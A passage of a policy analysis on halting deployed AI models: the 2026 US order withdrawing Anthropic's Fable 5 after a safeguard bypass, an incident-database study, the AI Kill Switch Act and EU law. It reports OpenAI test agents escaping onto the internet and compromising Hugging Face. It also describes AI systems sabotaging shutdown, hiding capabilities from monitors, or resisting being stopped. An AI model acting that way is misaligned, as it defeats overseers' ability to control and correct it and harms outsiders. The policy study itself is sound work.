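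The best argument for the order relies on Anthropic's own judgement. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the company had decided the version without these safeguards was too dangerous to release publicly. Fable 5 was therefore acceptable only because of its safeguards, so evidence of a way around them was a reason to worry even if the first results were harmless. Anthropic's tests examined only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, so they could not show what a more persistent attacker might have obtained from the stronger model.

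This argument justifies an urgent investigation more easily than a withdrawal. Anthropic said before and after the order that no model can resist every bypass. If that is right, a rule that any bypass justifies withdrawal would keep every model of this strength off the market. The government needed some evidence that this bypass led to dangerous capabilities, and Moussouris's reading of Amazon's report suggests that the report did not provide it. Officials may have had other evidence, but after receiving Lutnick's letter, Anthropic still had to work out what it needed to rebut. An FAA emergency order, by contrast, must contain findings of fact.

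There may have been other reasons for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their discussions of the bypass. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

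The two sides also disagree about whether the order was avoidable. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down.

#### A return in two stages

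Lutnick's order did not list repairs that would end it. Officials initially wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, although many security experts consider such safeguards impossible. Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained under control, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the danger depends on who is using the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*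 (Axios, 2026).

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, which drew on a letter seen by Reuters.

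The technical remedy was a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. That figure does not measure resistance to other techniques. The company also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the decision to stop the model, which the old safeguards had prompted.

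The fix made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary work. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already set the safeguards at launch to block more harmless requests than in any earlier release.

Unlike the 737 MAX, which returned to service under a public directive listing the required changes, Fable 5 returned under terms negotiated privately with one company. Another developer could learn from those terms that cooperation helps, but not which test its model would have to pass. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new models.

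### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

These cases are unusual. Perez looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. His copy dated from May 2026, before the Fable order. He used 80 incidents to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He resolved their disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and decided the hard cases himself. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

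In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Decision by a company or other private institution | 76 |
| Order by a government agency or executive | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cut-off by a platform or infrastructure provider | 34 |
| Automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

Orders like the three described above therefore ended about 5 percent of the incidents.

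Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. In 340 cases, someone had the means to stop the system but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified 506 as lacking legal or institutional authority and 126 as lacking the technology.

The proportions reverse for the systems that most resemble aircraft. Authority was the missing element in only 20 percent of cases involving physical harm, and in only 14 percent of cases involving systems that acted with little human supervision. A law modelled on grounding orders would not have been enough in most of these cases, because nobody had yet built a way to stop the system in time.

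The 80 percent figure is more reliable than the explanation for it. In 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent. After correction for chance, the agreement scores were 0.46 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models could also agree and be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five.

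He has no measure of agreement for the split between law and technology, and the split depends heavily on his choice to count deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. He recognised that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible, and a reader who gives more weight to that obstacle would classify many cases as technical gaps instead.

The definition of a stop also affects the count. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018 as a stop, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child, because the harm was already complete, although this was also true of the Uber crash. A broader definition that included every withdrawal after the event would lower the share of systems that nobody stopped. The database also contains only reported incidents, so it is less likely to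 include a system that someone quietly shut down before it hurt anyone.

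## Powers to halt a deployed AI model, and how they differ from grounding

No US statute specifically empowers an official to halt a general-purpose AI model, so the government used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI a week earlier, but Perez notes that it did not specify who may halt a deployed model and did not authorise mandatory licensing of new ones. He adds that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but do not give anyone the power to stop a running system.

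### Laws in force

In the European Union, the European Commission can ask a company to limit access to its general-purpose model, take it off the market or recall it, under Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

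The Commission may act where this is "necessary and appropriate", a vague threshold that is much looser than the two-part test for an airworthiness directive. It is likely to act more slowly than the FAA because it normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, although it can skip this step in urgent cases.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities require an AI system to be suspended, withdrawn or reassessed after a serious incident. Perez notes that Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows an "emergency shutdown" of services that use such technology.

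Such provisions are rare. Even the seven binding provisions among the forty instruments Perez surveyed do not fully explain how to coordinate a stop or what evidence to preserve. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure, but Perez points out that such requirements rarely specify who may use it and when.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

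The bill covers a company that operates an advanced AI system or a product containing one, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. As written, they appear to exclude a model that a company uses only internally, and perhaps one whose weights it publishes without hosting it.

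The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
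- Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

This test differs from aviation's because the incident must already have happened. The FAA grounded the 787 before anyone had died. Under the bill, the Secretary could not act on strong evidence that a model was about to help someone cause a disaster, but could act on a minor act of concealment, since only the second kind of incident has a minimum size.

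In a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors presented the bill as a response to two recent episodes, but the emergency power probably would not have covered either. The Fable 5 bypass did not fit any of the four categories. The second episode was an OpenAI test in July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped onto the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, though lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion still applies once the agents have escaped.

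The Secretary would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could cut off one account or pattern of use, end all user access, stop the model from running, or shut the system down. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version.

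A company under an order would have to preserve the model weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary didn't respond within five days. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, the same deadline as for a grounding order. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, so 25 days of defiance could cost $500 million, the minimum annual revenue for a covered company.

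The bill would give companies 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to the Secretary, so the Secretary might hear of it too late to prevent further harm. The bill also sets no conditions for lifting an order. The Secretary would have to report the determination behind the order to Congress, but the company would not necessarily learn what it had to fix, a problem Anthropic faced in June.

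Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own AI kill switch bill in September, but senators did not expect it to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### Amodei's proposals and three bills in Congress

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. The government could have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model did not meet high safety standards. Models above a computing power threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block deployment only because of these risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

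The part of Amodei's plan that resembles grounding is reversing a release, and he developed it least. In his list of measures, he explains who would test a model before the government blocked it, but not how officials would withdraw one that people already depend on.

His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), went further, although he still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He now wanted the government to be able to use "a well-defined administrative process" to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He also wanted it to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*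 (Deutscher, 2026).

Amodei also suggested a waiting period before a much stronger model is allowed to help improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, by contrast, sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

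Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That approval is the closest equivalent in these bills to a type certificate, and it would give a regulator something specific to suspend.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public deployment. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

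The SAFE draft contains the closest counterpart to a grounding order. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. For more than a year, the Secretary could probably stop a model without the standards or evaluators that the draft considers necessary for judging one. The FAA, by contrast, already has certification rules and inspection records when it grounds aircraft.

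### Capture, politics and the wrong tests

Anthropic would gain influence over its own regulation if Congress adopted its plans, and Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that critics had accused the company of regulatory capture. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers gave the critics evidence. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. The draft might even have made it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

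The November essay is more demanding. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stronger safety laws in most areas and opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for either, but lawmakers should judge Anthropic by the bill text it supports, and the October draft was a poor start.

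Regulators can also be captured when they depend on industry expertise, as the 737 MAX showed. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a rule against releasing any model without a federal assessment is only as strong as the agency's capacity to carry one out. It suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private assessment industry.

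Political misuse is harder to prevent. A president could use a halt power to punish a company or favour its rival, and can dismiss all three officials involved under the AI Kill Switch Act. Supporters can reply that the government has already stopped two models by sending a letter in which it did not explain its concern, so a statute with deadlines and court review would be an improvement. But the bill would amend only the Homeland Security Act, so the Commerce Secretary would keep the export powers he used in June and could use them again if the new procedure were inconvenient.

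A regulator might also test for the wrong risks. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless requirements while missing the most important risks. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to list. If he is wrong, a power to stop models after release becomes more valuable, because the government could use it against dangers the tests missed. The power would need a broader trigger than his four risks, however, which would leave more room for political misuse.

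### Where an AI model differs from an aircraft

A regulator cannot recall an open-weight model the way it can find and ground every aircraft of a type. It could order the developer and large hosting companies to stop offering the model, but anyone who had already downloaded a copy could keep running it, so the most important decision about these models comes before release.

A hosted model is easier to withdraw than an aircraft fleet, since grounding a fleet can require dozens of airlines to cooperate. Anthropic removed both of its models within hours in June.

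It can also be unclear which models count as the same type. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, differed only in their safeguards. Customers can train a model further on their own data, which may introduce a fault or remove one.

The FAA can partly address this by grounding aircraft that share a component, as it did after the door-plug accident. An order could similarly name a set of model weights or a safeguard, but the authority would need to know which products contained it, and there is no public register of AI models equivalent to an aircraft register.

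Investigators know from the start what type of aircraft has crashed. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face ended the attack but did not know who was behind it. According to Perez, OpenAI established only four days later that its own agents were responsible. During those four days, a government with full power to halt the model would not have known which company to give the order to.

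Stopping a system can also do harm, which is why the FAA let 737 MAXs that were already in the air when it grounded them in 2019 fly on and land. A hospital or a security team may likewise lose its model in the middle of a task. An authority can reduce this harm by allowing a short handover or the use of an earlier version of the model, as the AI Kill Switch Act contemplates. But a handover gives a dangerous system more time to act, so the authority has to know what the system is doing before deciding whether to allow one.

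Withdrawing a model from the public does not stop its developer from using it. Boeing, too, continued to fly the MAX for tests during the grounding, but those flights threatened few people outside the aircraft. OpenAI's July test showed that internal use of an AI model can harm outsiders. Both Amodei's November plan and the SAFE draft therefore cover internal deployment. A sufficiently capable AI system might also resist or work around an attempt to stop it, which an aircraft cannot do.

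### Stopping an agent halfway through a batch of payments

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay 1,000 invoices. Another company provides the model, and the manufacturer runs the agent and its payment software on servers rented from a cloud host. Someone then discovers that the agent has been accepting forged bank details. By then, the bank has completed 300 payments, the agent has approved another 200 that are waiting in the payment software, and it has not examined the remaining 500 invoices.

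| Who stops the agent | 300 completed payments | 200 approved payments | 500 unexamined invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | No effect | Still go out on schedule | Remain unpaid, unless the software switches to another model |
| Manufacturer | No effect, but it can ask the bank to recover the money | Do not go out if it empties the queue | Remain unpaid |
| Cloud host | No effect | Wait while the servers are off, but may go out on restart | Remain unpaid while the servers are off |

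The manufacturer can do the most about its own payments because it has the records and the bank login, but stopping its own agent doesn't protect other firms whose agents have the same fault. The model provider can protect all of them from new mistakes, but doing so interrupts customers whose agents work properly. The cloud host has the least precise control. If it cuts the power after a payment is sent but before the software records it, the software may pay the same invoice again when it restarts.

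An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would probably go to the model provider, since a manufacturer paying its own bills does not sell AI services. The 200 approved payments would still go out unless the manufacturer also acted. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where someone can halt it, and an emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on. These measures would cover the waiting payments, though somebody would still have to coordinate the stops. No order could undo the 300 completed payments, just as grounding an aircraft cannot undo a crash.

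### Suspensions across borders

In the EU, the reach of a suspension depends on who orders it. When the Commission acts against a general-purpose model under Article 93 of the AI Act, its measure can cover the whole EU market at once. For many other AI systems, a national authority acts first under Article 79. If the company does not correct the problem, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system in its own country, and must notify the Commission and the other member states.

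When one national authority restricts an AI system, the others normally have three months to object. If none does, the restriction counts as justified under the AI Act, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If one objects, the Commission decides, normally within six months of the original notification. This is much slower than EASA's response in March 2019, when it suspended the Boeing 737 MAX across the EU two days after the second crash. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT relied on privacy law and did not bind other member states.

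Outside the EU, no country has a duty to follow another's suspension or to explain its own. Aviation has a state of design because governments certify aircraft under a treaty with shared minimum standards. Governments do not generally certify frontier models, and no treaty sets standards for them, so other countries have no certificate to recognise or reject. The United States would be the obvious state of design for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But when it acted in June 2026 to block foreigners' access to two models, foreign governments had no agreed right to see the evidence or take part in the decision to restore access.

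The MONITOR Act would create an American approval that other governments could choose to rely on. They would have little reason to do so without access to the test results, and the MAX gave them reason to want their own experts to examine those results. Amodei has called for the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety, and in his November essay he welcomed White House steps towards a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could warn another government about a dangerous model, but each government would still have to decide for itself whether to stop the model.
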